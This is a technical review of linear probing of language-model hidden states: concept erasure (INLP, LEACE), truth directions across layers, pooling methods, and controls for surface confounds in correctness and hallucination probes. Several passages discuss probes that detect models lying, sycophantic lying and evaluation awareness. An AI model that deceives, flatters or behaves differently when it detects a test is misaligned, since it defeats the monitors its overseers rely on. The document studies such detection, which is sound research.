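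INLP can need many rounds because deleting w doesn't make the classes' average hidden states equal. *LEACE* (2023) proves that linear erasure succeeds exactly when these averages are equal. Suppose that correct and wrong examples have the same average hidden state, μ. Any linear probe then has the same average score, w·μ + b, in both classes. The usual losses, including logistic regression's, are convex, so the average loss over a set of scores is never lower than the loss at their average. Replacing every score with w·μ + b therefore can't increase the loss, so no linear probe beats the best constant guess. Conversely, if no linear probe beats the best constant guess under logistic regression's loss, the averages must be equal.

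The theorem is about convex losses, so it doesn't strictly cover accuracy or AUROC. Suppose that correct examples score 1 nine times in ten and −9 otherwise, while wrong examples always score 0. Both groups average 0, yet the AUROC is 0.9. Logistic regression would not find this pattern, because with enough data its best weight here is zero.

The theorem leads to a more economical method, also called LEACE, for least-squares concept erasure. Let δ = μ⁺ − μ⁻ be the difference between the class averages, and let μ now be the average of all the hidden states. With two classes and an invertible covariance matrix Σ, the method simplifies to

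h′ = h − δ [v·(h − μ)] / (v·δ), where v = Σ⁻¹δ

The erasure method applies a probe v, which accounts for noise in the data, to each hidden state, then subtracts the corresponding multiple of δ. This makes the two averages equal in one step, with the smallest possible average squared change to the hidden states. Marks and Tegmark connect this to their own probes by noting that a projection that removes only one dimension can erase the label only if that dimension is the difference of means.

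INLP deletes many more dimensions than LEACE. *LEACE* compared the two methods on 18 part-of-speech tags in the language model BERT. INLP removed 360 dimensions over 20 rounds and still left some of the part-of-speech information, while LEACE removed all the linearly available information by deleting only 17 dimensions.

### General and specific directions

Ying and colleagues first applied INLP to all their domains together. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on a test in which the model lies about insider trading. Four more directions, each orthogonal to the others and to the first, also worked well across domains. The researchers then removed these five directions, along with those shared by smaller groups of domains, and trained probes on one domain at a time. Most of the new directions were accurate on their own domain but near chance on the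 others.

Five general directions can come from fewer than five general signals. Logistic regression tilts w away from noise, so w usually differs from δ, and deleting w leaves part of δ behind. The next round can then find what is left of the same signal.

The specific directions are ambiguous in another way. A direction that separates true from false statements in only one dataset could reflect a special kind of truth or a quirk of that dataset. Gemini-3-Pro wrote the statements for four of the five truth types, and the researchers acknowledge that its text may contain spurious features.

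In another experiment, they used LEACE to erase one truth type and then retrained the probes. Scores on the erased type fell to chance, as expected from the theorem. Probes for the other types still worked perfectly on their own domains but no longer transferred to some of the others. This rules out the strictest version of the general view, in which true and false statements of every type differ only along one shared direction, because erasing one type would then have erased them all. There could still be a general direction alongside cues that apply more narrowly.

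To see whether the model uses these directions, the researchers added them to the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B as it processed 1,024 factual questions. For each question, they measured

log P(right answer) − log P(wrong answer)

where the wrong answer was of the same type, such as another person's name. The 14 specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, and the single general direction lowered it by 0.07. These are small effects: the odds of the right answer over the wrong one rose by about 5% or fell by about 7%. The paper reports no random directions for comparison. The direction specific to sycophancy did more harm than the general one, so the general direction may have failed because it mixed factual truth with sycophancy.

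Ying and colleagues suggest that general directions may be useful for monitoring a model but not for changing what it does. One general direction is too little evidence for that conclusion, especially since a direction that Marks and Tegmark derived from statements about cities strongly affected how LLaMA-2 judged translations.

Comparing base models with the chat models made from them is more informative about failed transfer. Probes trained on factual, logical and fictional truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base versions of both Llama-70B and Llama-8B, but 0.62 and 0.59, respectively, in the chat versions. The Qwen models showed the same drop, but only when the researchers penalised large weights more heavily.

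So transfer can weaken even when the tasks and the skills they need stay the same. The researchers suggest that this separation may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic, though they didn't test whether it causes the behaviour. The choice of layer can matter as much. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that probes trained on plain statements gave reversed scores on negated statements in early layers but transferred well to them in middle layers.

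### One signal or several added together

The joint probe might also succeed by combining unrelated cues from different domains. Suppose that cue a separates true from false in domain A and is constant in domain B, while cue b does the reverse. A probe with the direction a + b then works in both domains, although they share no cue. Activations have thousands of dimensions and there are only about ten domains, so one direction could easily combine a separate cue for each. Azizian and colleagues added up seven separate probes, and the result worked well. Ying and colleagues suggest that their general directions may be sums of specific ones.

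The inverted dataset strengthens this objection. A joint probe that tracked only literal truth would classify that dataset backwards, but the joint probe did well on it. It may have found a more abstract signal, such as whether a statement breaks the speaker's instructions, or it may have combined one cue for ordinary statements with another for the dishonest role. One control would be to reverse the labels in a random half of the domains before joint training. If a probe trained this way did just as well, success in joint training would not be evidence of a shared signal.

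A more direct test is to leave a whole domain out of training. A probe that uses a shared signal should still work on that domain, while one that combines separate cues should fail if none came from it. Sycophancy partly provides this test, and the scores of about 0.6 in chat models are evidence against a strong general signal. Ying and colleagues accept that detecting sycophantic lying reliably still requires training on examples of it. In the earlier held-out tests, Liu and colleagues' probes did much better than guessing on unseen datasets, but Azizian and colleagues' fell far short of probes trained on the target task.

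Broad training may also reduce accuracy. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) found that the best single probe for detecting deception improved AUROC by 0.032 over a baseline, whereas matching probes to types of deception improved it by 0.108. The second figure is an upper limit, because the researchers chose the matches after seeing the results.

Transfer to a new topic doesn't establish a general signal if the format stays the same. In *Rift* (2026), probes trained on lies about one subject (geography, science or history) had an AUROC of 1.000 on both of the others. All the lies came from the same template, so the probes may have learned the template. *Rift* proposes a stricter test that trains on one format of deception and tests on another.

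A probe's transfer score can reflect wording that the source and target datasets share. To check for this, *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trains a classifier on only the words of the source dataset and tests it on the target dataset. The resulting score is a "transfer floor" that a probe must beat. On Marks and Tegmark's data, a tree-based classifier trained on city statements got only 35% of the negated versions right, because it had memorised which city and country went together and inserting "not" reversed every label. A probe that scores below chance on negated statements could have memorised the same pairings, so even a below-chance score needs to be compared with the word-only classifier's score.

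## Whether the choice and pooling of layers changes what a probe finds

A model builds up its hidden states layer by layer, so a probe's success on new data can depend on which layer it reads. Researchers can look for the right layer or combine several. Sadasivan averaged the last four layers for the cooking answers, and the probe still missed its targets. How much that failure rules out depends on where correctness signals appear in a model and how averaging affects them.

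### Negation in early and middle layers

In 2024, Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann showed that classifiers trained on plain true and false statements failed on negated versions of them. Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler proposed an explanation in the same year. In their account, true and false statements differ along two directions: a general one, t_G, which keeps its sign when a statement contains "not", and a polarity-dependent one, t_P, which reverses. Let τ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be 1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. The part of the hidden state that varies with truth is then

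τ t_G + τp t_P

The product τp is 1 for both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", so t_P corresponds to Marks and Tegmark's association feature.

The formula predicts when a probe will transfer to negated statements. The difference of means is 2(t_G + t_P) for plain statements and 2(t_G − t_P) for negated ones. Suppose that a probe uses the first of these as its weights, and that t_G and t_P are at right angles. On negated statements, the average score of the true ones minus the average score of the false ones is

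4(‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖²)

The probe transfers if t_G is the longer direction, scores near chance if the two are equally long, and gives reversed scores if t_P is longer.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* looked for this pattern across the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers trained a logistic-regression probe at each layer on Marks and Tegmark's plain statements about cities. From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on held-out plain statements. But on negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0, meaning they scored nearly every true statement below nearly every false one. Probes from the middle layers transferred well.

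The researchers also found that t_P accounted for about 0.38 of the truth-related variance at layer 7, and t_G for about 0.1. At layer 12 each accounted for about 0.33, and by layer 16 t_G accounted for more than t_P, whose share was falling. Bürger and his colleagues had also studied layer 12, in an earlier Llama model, so the two directions they found may reflect an intermediate stage of processing rather than the final representation of truth.

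The early probes must be detecting which city goes with which country, which takes factual knowledge. Polarity alone can't separate true from false among plain statements, because they all have the same polarity. The Boston researchers conclude that early probes may capture surface features such as polarity, but a better description is that the early layers have retrieved the fact and not yet combined it with the word "not".

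Cross-validation on plain statements would not have revealed the problem, because probes at layers 5 and 20 both score very well there. A researcher who picks a layer by its accuracy on the training dataset can end up with a probe that gives reversed answers on other data.

### No single best layer

The same study compared nine tasks. Simple facts, negated facts and pairs of facts joined by "and" became easy to classify in the early to middle layers. Arithmetic statements such as "37 + 15 = 52" became easy to classify much later, and at layer 12 a probe trained on one-step sums had an AUROC of only about 0.65. Statements that required counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany" followed by five cities, also became easy to classify only in later layers.

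With only two cities in the list, the counting statements behaved like simple facts, probably because the model can check each city separately without counting. Adding a third city reduced the best AUROC from almost 1.0 to roughly 0.8. Using a late layer did not make the probes generalize to longer lists, either. At layer 25, a probe trained on two-city lists scored 0.57 on five-city lists, while one trained on five-city lists scored 0.82. The harder statements are also longer, so difficulty may not be the only cause.

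The best layer also depends on the prompt. The researchers put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it. For simple facts, the truth directions found with this prompt were almost orthogonal to those found with bare statements, and probes trained on bare statements did much worse at some layers. But asking for a judgement improved transfer from arithmetic to facts. Probes trained on two-step sums at layer 25 transferred weakly to simple facts without an instruction but reached an average AUROC of 0.96 with one.

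In one control, the researchers kept the question but dropped "Answer:", and the directions stayed close to the originals. In another, they kept "Answer:" but replaced the question with "Green table running bright". The directions then changed, though less than with a real question, and transfer did not improve. The improvement in transfer therefore seems to need both a question and a position where the model is about to reply. At that position, a probe may partly detect the reply that follows.

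Wu and Wei give the most detailed account of how probe results vary by layer for short factual statements. Using 100,000 labels, they probed the last token at every layer of seven Qwen2.5 models. The best layer was 64% to 80% of the way through the model at every size, and the error rose again in later layers. Probing the best layer instead of the last one raised AUROC by 0.084 in the smallest model and 0.018 in the largest.

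This range does not hold for every model. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) trained probes to separate factual from hallucinated (invented or unsupported) answers supplied with three benchmarks. For Qwen2.5-7B, the best layer was 18 of 28, next to the layer 19 that Wu and Wei found with quite different data. For Llama-3.1-8B, the best layers were 12 to 14 of 32, about 40% of the way through. In the instruction-trained version of that model, t_G and t_P are equally strong at layer 12, so the layer that does best on a benchmark may still mix truth with association.

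How the best layer changes with model size depends on the property being probed. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* examines evaluation awareness, which is whether a model's hidden states distinguish a test from ordinary use. In Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2, the best layer for detecting it moved from late in the smaller models to early in the larger ones. The best depth for detecting truth in Qwen2.5 does not shift this way.

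### Five ways to combine layers

Combining layers avoids having to choose one, but the methods called pooling differ in what they let a probe learn. Let h₁ to h_K be the hidden states of K layers for the same token.

| Method | Score | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged layers | w·(h₁ + … + h_K)/K + b | One vector for all layers |
| Concatenation | w₁·h₁ + … + w_K·h_K + b | One vector per layer, fitted together |
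| Layer ensemble | Average of the K probes' predictions | One vector per layer, fitted separately |
| Simple learned attention | w·(α₁h₁ + … + α_K h_K) + b | One vector, with a learned share α for each layer |
| All layers and tokens | Concatenation at every token, then a rule for combining the tokens' scores | One vector per layer |

The limit on averaged layers follows from multiplying out the first score:

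w·(h₁ + … + h_K)/K = (w/K)·h₁ + … + (w/K)·h_K

A probe with weights w on the average of K layers' activations is equivalent to a probe on the concatenated activations that uses the same weights, w/K, at every layer. If the direction that represents truth differs between layers, no single w can match it at every layer.

Suppose that each of two layers separates correct from wrong answers by one standard deviation, and that the noise is equally large in every direction and independent between the layers. Either layer alone gives an AUROC of 0.76. The result of combining them depends on the angle between their truth directions. (For simplicity, the ensemble here averages the probes' scores, not their probabilities.)

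| Truth directions in the two layers | Averaged layers | Layer ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| At right angles | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Opposite | 0.50 | 0.84 |

In the last row, correct answers lie at +½ in the first layer and −½ in the second, and wrong answers have the signs reversed. Both average to zero across the layers, so a probe on the average can't tell them apart. An ensemble gives the second layer a negative weight, which makes the two layers' predictions agree. A probe on the concatenated layers can do the same.

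Learned attention does not necessarily solve this problem. In *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026) test a simple version that computes a number between −1 and 1 for each layer and converts these numbers into positive shares that add up to one. A positive share can't reverse a layer's sign, so opposite directions still tend to cancel. The largest share can also be at most e², or about 7.4, times the smallest. With the 28 layers of Llama-3.2-3B plus the input embedding, no layer can receive more than 21% of the total, so the method can give one layer more weight but can't use it alone. More elaborate attention probes transform the hidden states before combining them, which removes these limits.

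Neighbouring layers probably don't reverse direction very often. Each layer adds its output to the previous hidden state, so a reversal would require one layer to write twice the existing signal with the opposite sign. If u_ℓ is what layer ℓ adds and L is the number of layers, the average of the last four hidden states is

h_(L−3) + ¾ u_(L−2) + ½ u_(L−1) + ¼ u_L

The average of the last four hidden states equals the hidden state from three layers before the end, plus reduced amounts of what the last three layers added. When those additions are small, the average is almost the same as any one of the four states. Averaging across the whole model is riskier. In the Boston study, probes for simple facts pointed in different directions in the early layers, and their directions became more similar only after a sharp change in the middle layers.

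### Why an ensemble gains so little

An ensemble improves accuracy to the extent that its probes make different mistakes. Suppose that K probes each separate the classes by d standard deviations, and that the noise in any two of them has a correlation of ρ. Averaging their scores leaves the difference between the class averages unchanged and multiplies the variance of the noise by (1 + (K − 1)ρ)/K. The separation becomes

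d × √[ K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ) ]

Averaging five equally strong probes more than doubles the signal relative to the noise's standard deviation if the probes' noise is independent. If the noise has a correlation of 0.9, the gain is only 4%, and no number of probes would raise it above about 5%. Noise in neighbouring layers is probably highly correlated, because each hidden state contains the previous one, including anything unusual about that particular answer.

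Lee and colleagues tested LayerMix, an ensemble method that scores every layer by cross-validation on the training data, keeps the best five, trains a logistic-regression probe on each, and averages the five predictions. They used Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B with TruthfulQA and two sets of dialogues. All the probes read the last token, so the comparison is mostly about layers. The table gives the average AUROC over the nine combinations of model and dataset.

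| Layers used | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Last layer | 0.918 |
| Middle layer | 0.941 |
| Best single layer, chosen with hindsight | 0.952 |
| Ensemble of the best three | 0.952 |
| Ensemble of the best five (LayerMix) | 0.954 |
| Ensemble of the best ten | 0.952 |
| Ensemble of all layers | 0.944 |
| Learned attention over layers | 0.928 |
| Concatenation of three layers | 0.870 |

LayerMix's AUROC is only 0.002 higher than that of the best single layer. If its five probes each had an AUROC of 0.952 and their noise were independent, the ensemble should reach about 0.9999. Under the formula above, the actual gain implies a correlation of about 0.97 between layers. This estimate is rough because it relies on a tiny difference between rounded averages, but it shows that the extra layers add little new information.

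LayerMix is practical because it can be used without identifying the best layer in advance. It improved on the last layer by 0.036 and on the middle layer by 0.013. In a larger test with 25 models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, it matched or beat the best single layer in 72 of 75 cases. An ensemble of all layers loses part of LayerMix's advantage over single layers, mostly on TruthfulQA, where it scored 0.916 compared with 0.942 for LayerMix. On one of the dialogue sets, using all layers worked as well as choosing five.

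The scores for concatenation and learned attention should be interpreted with some caution. The concatenated probe used layers a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through each model, so it could have matched the middle layer's 0.941 by giving the other two layers zero weight. Its much lower score must therefore come from how the researchers fitted it, not from a lack of information. It had three times as many weights to learn from the same examples, which may explain the lower score. The attention probe comes from a method designed for answers that a model generates itself, and Lee and colleagues trained it with three-fold instead of five-fold cross-validation, which left fewer examples for training.

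### Pooling and transfer

Averaging probes across layers reduces noise that differs between layers but keeps any shortcut that every layer contains, so it can make bad transfer worse. Suppose each layer's probe score combines a correctness signal with a gap of 0.5 between correct and wrong answers, a length signal with a gap of 1, and independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging four of these probes halves the noise but leaves both gaps unchanged.

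| Dataset | Total gap | One probe | Ensemble of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training dataset | 1.5 | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| New dataset where the length signal reverses | −0.5 | 0.36 | 0.24 |

The ensemble scores higher in cross-validation but lower on the new data because it tracks the wrong feature more consistently. Both changes would be smaller with real layers, which share most of their noise.

The transfer results in Lee and colleagues' study come from single-layer probes, but they show how large a loss in accuracy an ensemble would have to overcome. The difference-of-means directions from different datasets had an average cosine of about 0.12. For Mistral-7B, probes moved to a new dataset reached an average AUROC of only 0.70, even after adjustment with 500 labelled examples from it, compared with 0.93 for probes trained on the full dataset. In a small trial with TruthfulQA, the researchers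 also applied the direction they had found in the benchmark's own answers to answers written by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The AUROC was 0.477, compared with 0.943 for the best probe on the benchmark's answers.

Lee and colleagues attribute the differences between datasets to different types of hallucination. Their evidence is that two halves of TruthfulQA with different question categories gave very similar directions (cosine 0.85). But the two halves also share a format and a group of writers, so style could explain the result equally well. Under either explanation, averaging the predictions of probes that have all learned a dataset-specific direction does not produce a general one.

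Pooling methods can still differ in how well they transfer. Meyoyan and Del Corro trained probes to detect toxic prompts, using all the layers and tokens of Llama-3.2-3B. They compared fixed pooling (an average or a maximum), the simple attention described above, and the more complex multi-head self-attention. They tested every probe on prompts from the ToxicChat dataset and measured F1, which combines the share of toxic prompts that a probe flags with the share of flagged prompts that are toxic.

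| Pooling method | Trained on ToxicChat | Trained on another dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed pooling | 73.5 | 53.3 |
| Simple attention | 80.5 | 64.8 |
| Multi-head self-attention | 84.5 | 72.9 |

The most complex probe, which used self-attention, beat fixed pooling by 11 points on familiar data and by almost 20 on transfer. This is good evidence that, at least for toxicity, fixed pooling can discard information that would have transferred. It doesn't show that the lost information was spread across layers, because the researchers changed the pooling of tokens and layers together. A toxic phrase can occur anywhere in a prompt, and averaging over all the tokens dilutes it. The self-attention probe also had 35 million weights, compared with about 3,000 for fixed pooling.

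### Reading every layer and every token

Wu and Wei's main comparison has the same difficulty, but their additional experiments help separate the effect of using more tokens from the effect of using more layers. Their simpler probe reads one layer at the last token. The larger one divides each layer's hidden state by its typical magnitude, so that layers with large values don't dominate, and concatenates the results. It computes a score at every token, smooths the scores along the text, and takes the highest. For Qwen2.5-7B, the larger probe has 100,352 weights and the simpler one has 3,584.

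Which probe is better depends mainly on the number of labels. On the factual statements, the simpler probe did better at every model size when labels were scarce, by as much as 0.28 AUROC for the largest model with 32 labels. The larger probe first overtook it at 10,000 labels for the three largest models and at about 32,000 for the four smaller ones. With a million labels, the larger probe led by 0.08 for the 0.5-billion-parameter model but by less than 0.005 for the two largest. So in large models, a linear probe can get nearly as much information about these statements from one well-chosen layer at the last token as from the whole set of hidden states.

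Some of the larger probe's advantage in small models may come from reading more tokens. In another experiment, Wu and Wei used a single layer and let the probe learn how much weight to give each of the last 64 tokens. With 10,000 labels, this probe beat one that read only the last token by 0.046 AUROC for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and by 0.040 for the 7-billion one. With the same number of labels, the probe that read all the layers and tokens had not yet overtaken the last-token probe for either model. The single-layer experiment used a smaller test set, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that extra tokens can help without extra layers. With only 100 labels, the last token alone again worked best.

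Larger models usually have more layers, so the all-layer probe might improve with model size only because it has more layers to use. Wu and Wei checked this with three pairs of models that differ in size but have the same number of layers, such as the Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, which both have 28. Across their six tasks, the larger model in each pair had about 30% less error on average. Their scaling law predicts this reduction from the number of parameters alone, so the number of layers does not explain the improvement.

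### What an average of the last four layers can settle

These results make Sadasivan's test on the cooking answers weak evidence on whether another layer would have worked. In any model with more than 15 layers, the last four lie beyond 80% of its depth. That is past the best layer for factual statements in every Qwen2.5 model that Wu and Wei tested, and far past the best layers that Lee and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B. The best layers may be different in Gemma 4 E2B, or for long answers rather than short statements, but the average of the last four could easily have left out a signal in Gemma's middle layers.

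Averaging was also a poor way to search the four layers it included. If their hidden states were very similar, probing the average was almost the same as probing one layer. Otherwise, the probe had to use one set of weights for all four. The AUROC of 0.557 is therefore evidence against a strong correctness signal that lies in the same direction throughout the last four layers and can be found with 100 labelled answers, but it is not evidence about the earlier layers.

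A better test would score every layer by cross-validation on the original 100 answers, train separate probes on the best few, and average their predictions on the 193 new answers, which it would use only once. It should avoid concatenating layers, since Wu and Wei's larger probe did worst when there were so few labels. Success would show that the last layer had been the wrong place to look, but not that the probes had found correctness. Length and tone may also be easier to detect in some layers than in others, and cross-validation would favour those layers if length or tone predicted the labels. The early layers of Llama looked excellent until the researchers tested them on negated statements, where association and truth are negatively correlated. The equivalent for the cooking answers would be a test set in which long, confident answers are as likely to be wrong as short ones.

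## Whether the signal survives controls for surface features

Test sets in which length and tone no longer predict correctness are hard to build, so most researchers run easier checks on the data they already have. Correctness signals have survived several of these checks. But in two of the most dramatic results, accuracy fell from high to chance, and it would have done so whatever the probe had detected.

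### Classifiers that see only the surface

The simplest control is a classifier that uses surface features and no hidden states. Lee and colleagues used probes to separate factual from hallucinated answers in three benchmarks, and also tried to separate them by word count alone. Word count gave AUROCs of 0.546, 0.610 and 0.511, while their logistic-regression probes averaged 0.952. Removing length from the hidden states by regression changed the probes' AUROC by at most 0.003.

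Length therefore explains very little of those scores, but it is only one surface feature. In TruthfulQA, one of the three benchmarks, correct answers are often denials, so a probe could use denial as a shortcut that a length baseline can't detect.

Weak features can also add up. If several features are independent and normally distributed, and feature i separates correct from wrong answers by d_i standard deviations, the best weighted sum of them separates the classes by

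d = √(d₁² + d₂² + …)

A surface feature with an AUROC of 0.75 separates correct from incorrect answers by 0.95 standard deviations. Six independent features of this strength together give a gap of 2.3 standard deviations, which is an AUROC of 0.95. A researcher who tested the features one at a time would find none that came close to the probe's score.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) uses a stricter baseline. Its probes read the hidden state at the end of a question, before the model starts its answer, and predict whether the answer will be correct. The paper compares them with four classifiers given only the question. One uses the question's words, and the others use features such as length, the year mentioned, subject area and expected difficulty. A probe's margin is its accuracy minus that of the best of these classifiers.

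On 784 questions written for the study, the margin for Qwen3-1.7B was 2.4 percentage points, which is within the variation between folds. On two public trivia datasets with equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, the margins were larger and differed greatly between models.

| Model | PopQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4.4 points | 9.6 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 24.9 points | 21.3 points |

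The comparison slightly favours the probe, which gets the best of 29 layers in Qwen against the best of four competitors, but this can't produce a 20-point margin. Model size doesn't explain the margin either, since the larger Qwen3-4B had a margin of only 5.8 points on PopQA. Llama's probe might have been predicting refusals, which were common and counted as incorrect, but the margins without them were still 20.8 and 17.7 points. Llama's probes also kept 81% of their advantage over guessing when Kazei applied them to another dataset without retraining. So at least one small model has a substantial signal that these question features don't explain. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* reports a similar result for mathematics and coding, where probes on the hidden state before the answer did much better than question length or word frequencies.

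A probe can detect more than a surface feature even when that feature alone predicts the target better. *Verifiable but Not Predictable* (2026) studied how sentence embeddings represent the number of propositions in a sentence. The sentence's token count had a correlation of 0.810 with the number of propositions, higher than two of the three probes. After length was controlled for, the probes still scored 0.40 to 0.49, so they had detected something besides length. Several traditional rule-based measures fell to zero or below under the same control.

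### Comparing answers of similar length

A more direct control compares only answers that share the suspect feature. Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, used this control for length. They gave a model a source text, a question and another model's response, then averaged the first model's hidden states over the response. They trained a probe on these averages to predict whether human annotators had found anything in the response that the source didn't support. This differs slightly from correctness, because a response can faithfully repeat a mistake in its source.

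On 2,700 test responses, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.894, compared with 0.664 for length alone. When the researchers divided the responses into ten bands by length and compared responses only within a band, the probe's AUROC fell to 0.881. This is good evidence that length isn't the main explanation for the probe's performance, and the comparison doesn't assume a linear relation between length and the label.

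The type of task made more difference than length. The responses came from question answering, summarisation and writing up structured data, and the share with unsupported content ranged from 17.8% to 64.3% across tasks, so a probe that only recognised the task would rank many pairs of responses correctly. The average AUROC was 0.859 when Rathmayr and colleagues scored each task separately, and 0.857 when they separately scored the responses from each of the six models that wrote them.

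Banding becomes impractical when controlling for several features. Ten bands of length, three tasks and six models make 180 groups, with an average of 15 responses in each. Adding three levels of tone would reduce the average to five.

It also hides any harm the feature would do elsewhere. In the earlier example, the probe gives equal weight to a correctness signal and a length signal, each with a gap of one standard deviation.

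| Test data | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Length predicts correctness, as in training | 0.84 |
| All answers have the same length | 0.76 |
| Length varies but doesn't predict correctness | 0.69 |
| Length predicts correctness in reverse | 0.50 |

The probe scores 0.76 when comparing answers of equal length, so it detects something besides length. But it also uses length, and it could score much lower on new data.

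### Subtracting the feature from the hidden states

Residualising tries to take the feature out of the hidden states themselves. For a feature f, such as length, a regression predicts each entry of the hidden state as

h_j ≈ a_j + b_j f

and a new probe trains on what is left after subtracting the prediction.

*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) controls for prompt length in a test of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on 444 programming problems. The probe read the hidden state at the last token of the problem, before the model had written any code, and predicted whether the model's first attempt would pass the tests. Its AUROC was 0.881 with the original hidden states and 0.842 after prompt length was removed from them. Prompt length alone gave 0.657.

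A linear regression can leave some information about prompt length in the hidden states, for example if a hidden state marks only unusually long prompts. Di Cicco therefore also trained three nonlinear models on prompt length. None scored above 0.657, so leftover length information could not by itself produce a score of 0.842.

Controlling for prompt length probably leaves a good deal of information about answer length. Merzouk and colleagues' probes predicted answer length from activations at the end of the prompt, and in one test they beat a regression on the prompt's length and words. This could matter for the programming problems, because the model could write no more than 1,024 tokens. A longer program would be cut off and would probably fail its tests, so the correctness probe may partly predict which programs would exceed the limit. It may also detect difficulty, which prompt length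 captures poorly.

Residualising can remove too much as well as too little. Let y be 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, and suppose that the hidden state contains a real correctness signal, c·y. If R is the correlation between y and the feature, the regression attributes some of this signal to the feature and subtracts it. The gap between the class averages shrinks from c to

(1 − R²) c

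For a feature that predicts correctness as weakly as prompt length does here, R² is about 0.07 (assuming normal distributions), so controlling for the feature would remove only about 7% of a real signal's gap. If the feature completely determines the label, R² is 1 and controlling for it removes the entire gap.

### When the control removes the label

Sahoo and colleagues used a probe on Qwen3-14B's hidden states to classify 750 questions as deductive, inductive or abductive, with 100% accuracy. They then residualised the hidden states on the benchmark each question came from, the number of answer options and the length of the model's response. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing. They conclude that format accounts for the whole separation between the reasoning types.

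But each reasoning type came from its own benchmark. The best prediction of a hidden state from its benchmark is that benchmark's average, which is also the average for the reasoning type. Subtracting it gives all three types the same average, and the erasure theorem implies that a linear probe then has nothing to use. (The regression included a small penalty, so the averages may not match exactly.)

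The accuracy would have fallen to chance even if the model represented reasoning types perfectly. If true statements were stored in one file and false statements in another, with no difference in style, residualising on the file name would reduce a perfect truth probe to chance. That drop would not show that the probe had been detecting file names. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) uses the term "perfect aliasing" for cases where two properties always coincide, so the data can't show which one a probe detects. The residualising test establishes only that the two properties coincide here, which already follows from how the researchers chose the questions.

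Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that controlling for the benchmark may remove genuine signal, and they leave a test without that control to future work. Their other checks don't settle the question. A classifier given only the number of options reportedly scored 33.3%, which is puzzling because only the abductive questions had two options. Identifying those and guessing between the other two types should give about 67%. The probe still separated deductive from inductive questions almost perfectly when all of them had four options, so the number of options can't be the whole explanation. The benchmark's style remains a likely explanation, since logic passages and school science questions use very different words. Testing this would require a single benchmark that contains different types of reasoning.

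Lee and colleagues ran a similar test on correctness. They took the difference between the average hidden states of hallucinated and factual answers, δ, and removed the component along δ from every hidden state. The AUROC of a logistic-regression probe without a penalty on large weights fell from 0.928 to 0.499. They give this as one of five reasons to think that the probes detect hallucination and not superficial features. But removing δ makes the two averages equal, so the test shows only that a linear probe needs the averages to differ. The result would have been the same if δ had consisted entirely of a surface feature such as answer length.

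A well-tuned probe on the full hidden states reaches an AUROC of 0.952, even though the component along δ gives 0.834 by itself and everything else gives 0.499. The rest of the hidden state can help because it shares noise with the component along δ. Suppose one number equals the correctness signal plus some noise, and a second number equals the noise. The second is useless alone, but subtracting it from the first leaves the signal.

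Two more of the five reasons to think the probes detect correctness are weak. Probes trained on random labels scored at chance, but they would have done so even if the probes trained on real labels detected only length. The results were similar for Llama, Mistral and Qwen, but all three models were given the same texts, so the same differences in style could explain the similarity. The remaining reasons are the length tests and a steering experiment.

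### Changing only what makes an answer wrong

Minimal pairs control for features that nobody has thought to measure. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) uses pairs of true and false sentences that differ in one content word. It doesn't use "not" to make the false sentences, because negation adds its own signal and shifts every later token by one position. The changed word can still introduce a confound, such as the association between names in Wu and Wei's Wikidata pairs.

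Computer code makes such pairs possible for longer answers. In *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026) studied diffusion language models, which write by repeatedly revising a partly masked text. They made small edits to programs, such as replacing "<" with "<=", and matched passing and failing versions by the kind of edit. A difference-of-means probe on DiffuCoder-7B had an AUROC of 0.670 on 392 edited programs from one benchmark and 0.692 on 334 from another.

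These scores are well above chance, and differences in length or general style can't easily explain them. But they are well below the 0.842 that the same kind of probe reached when comparing the model's own attempts at the same problem. Broader differences between good and bad attempts may account for some of that 0.842, but a one-character fault may also be harder to detect. The higher figure comes from only 95 attempts at 19 problems, and Miglani and colleagues chose the best layer using the same scores they reported.

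Minimal pairs can also give misleading results. Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, hoped to find a better correctness direction by isolating the fault. They introduced errors into the reference solutions of two benchmarks using 20 kinds of small edit, such as changing "+" to "−" or deleting a statement. They kept only the edited programs that failed the tests, including 27,928 for BigCodeBench, a benchmark whose tasks require calls to external software libraries.

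Directions fitted to the BigCodeBench pairs separated new pairs of the same kind with high accuracy, but they did not transfer to picking the correct program out of four candidates. One possible reason is that every correct program in the pairs was an original and every wrong one was a damaged copy, so the probe may have detected lines that didn't fit the rest of the program. Such a probe would miss a model's own mistakes when they do fit. In one of the paper's examples, a program adds up numbers at odd positions when the task asked for even ones.

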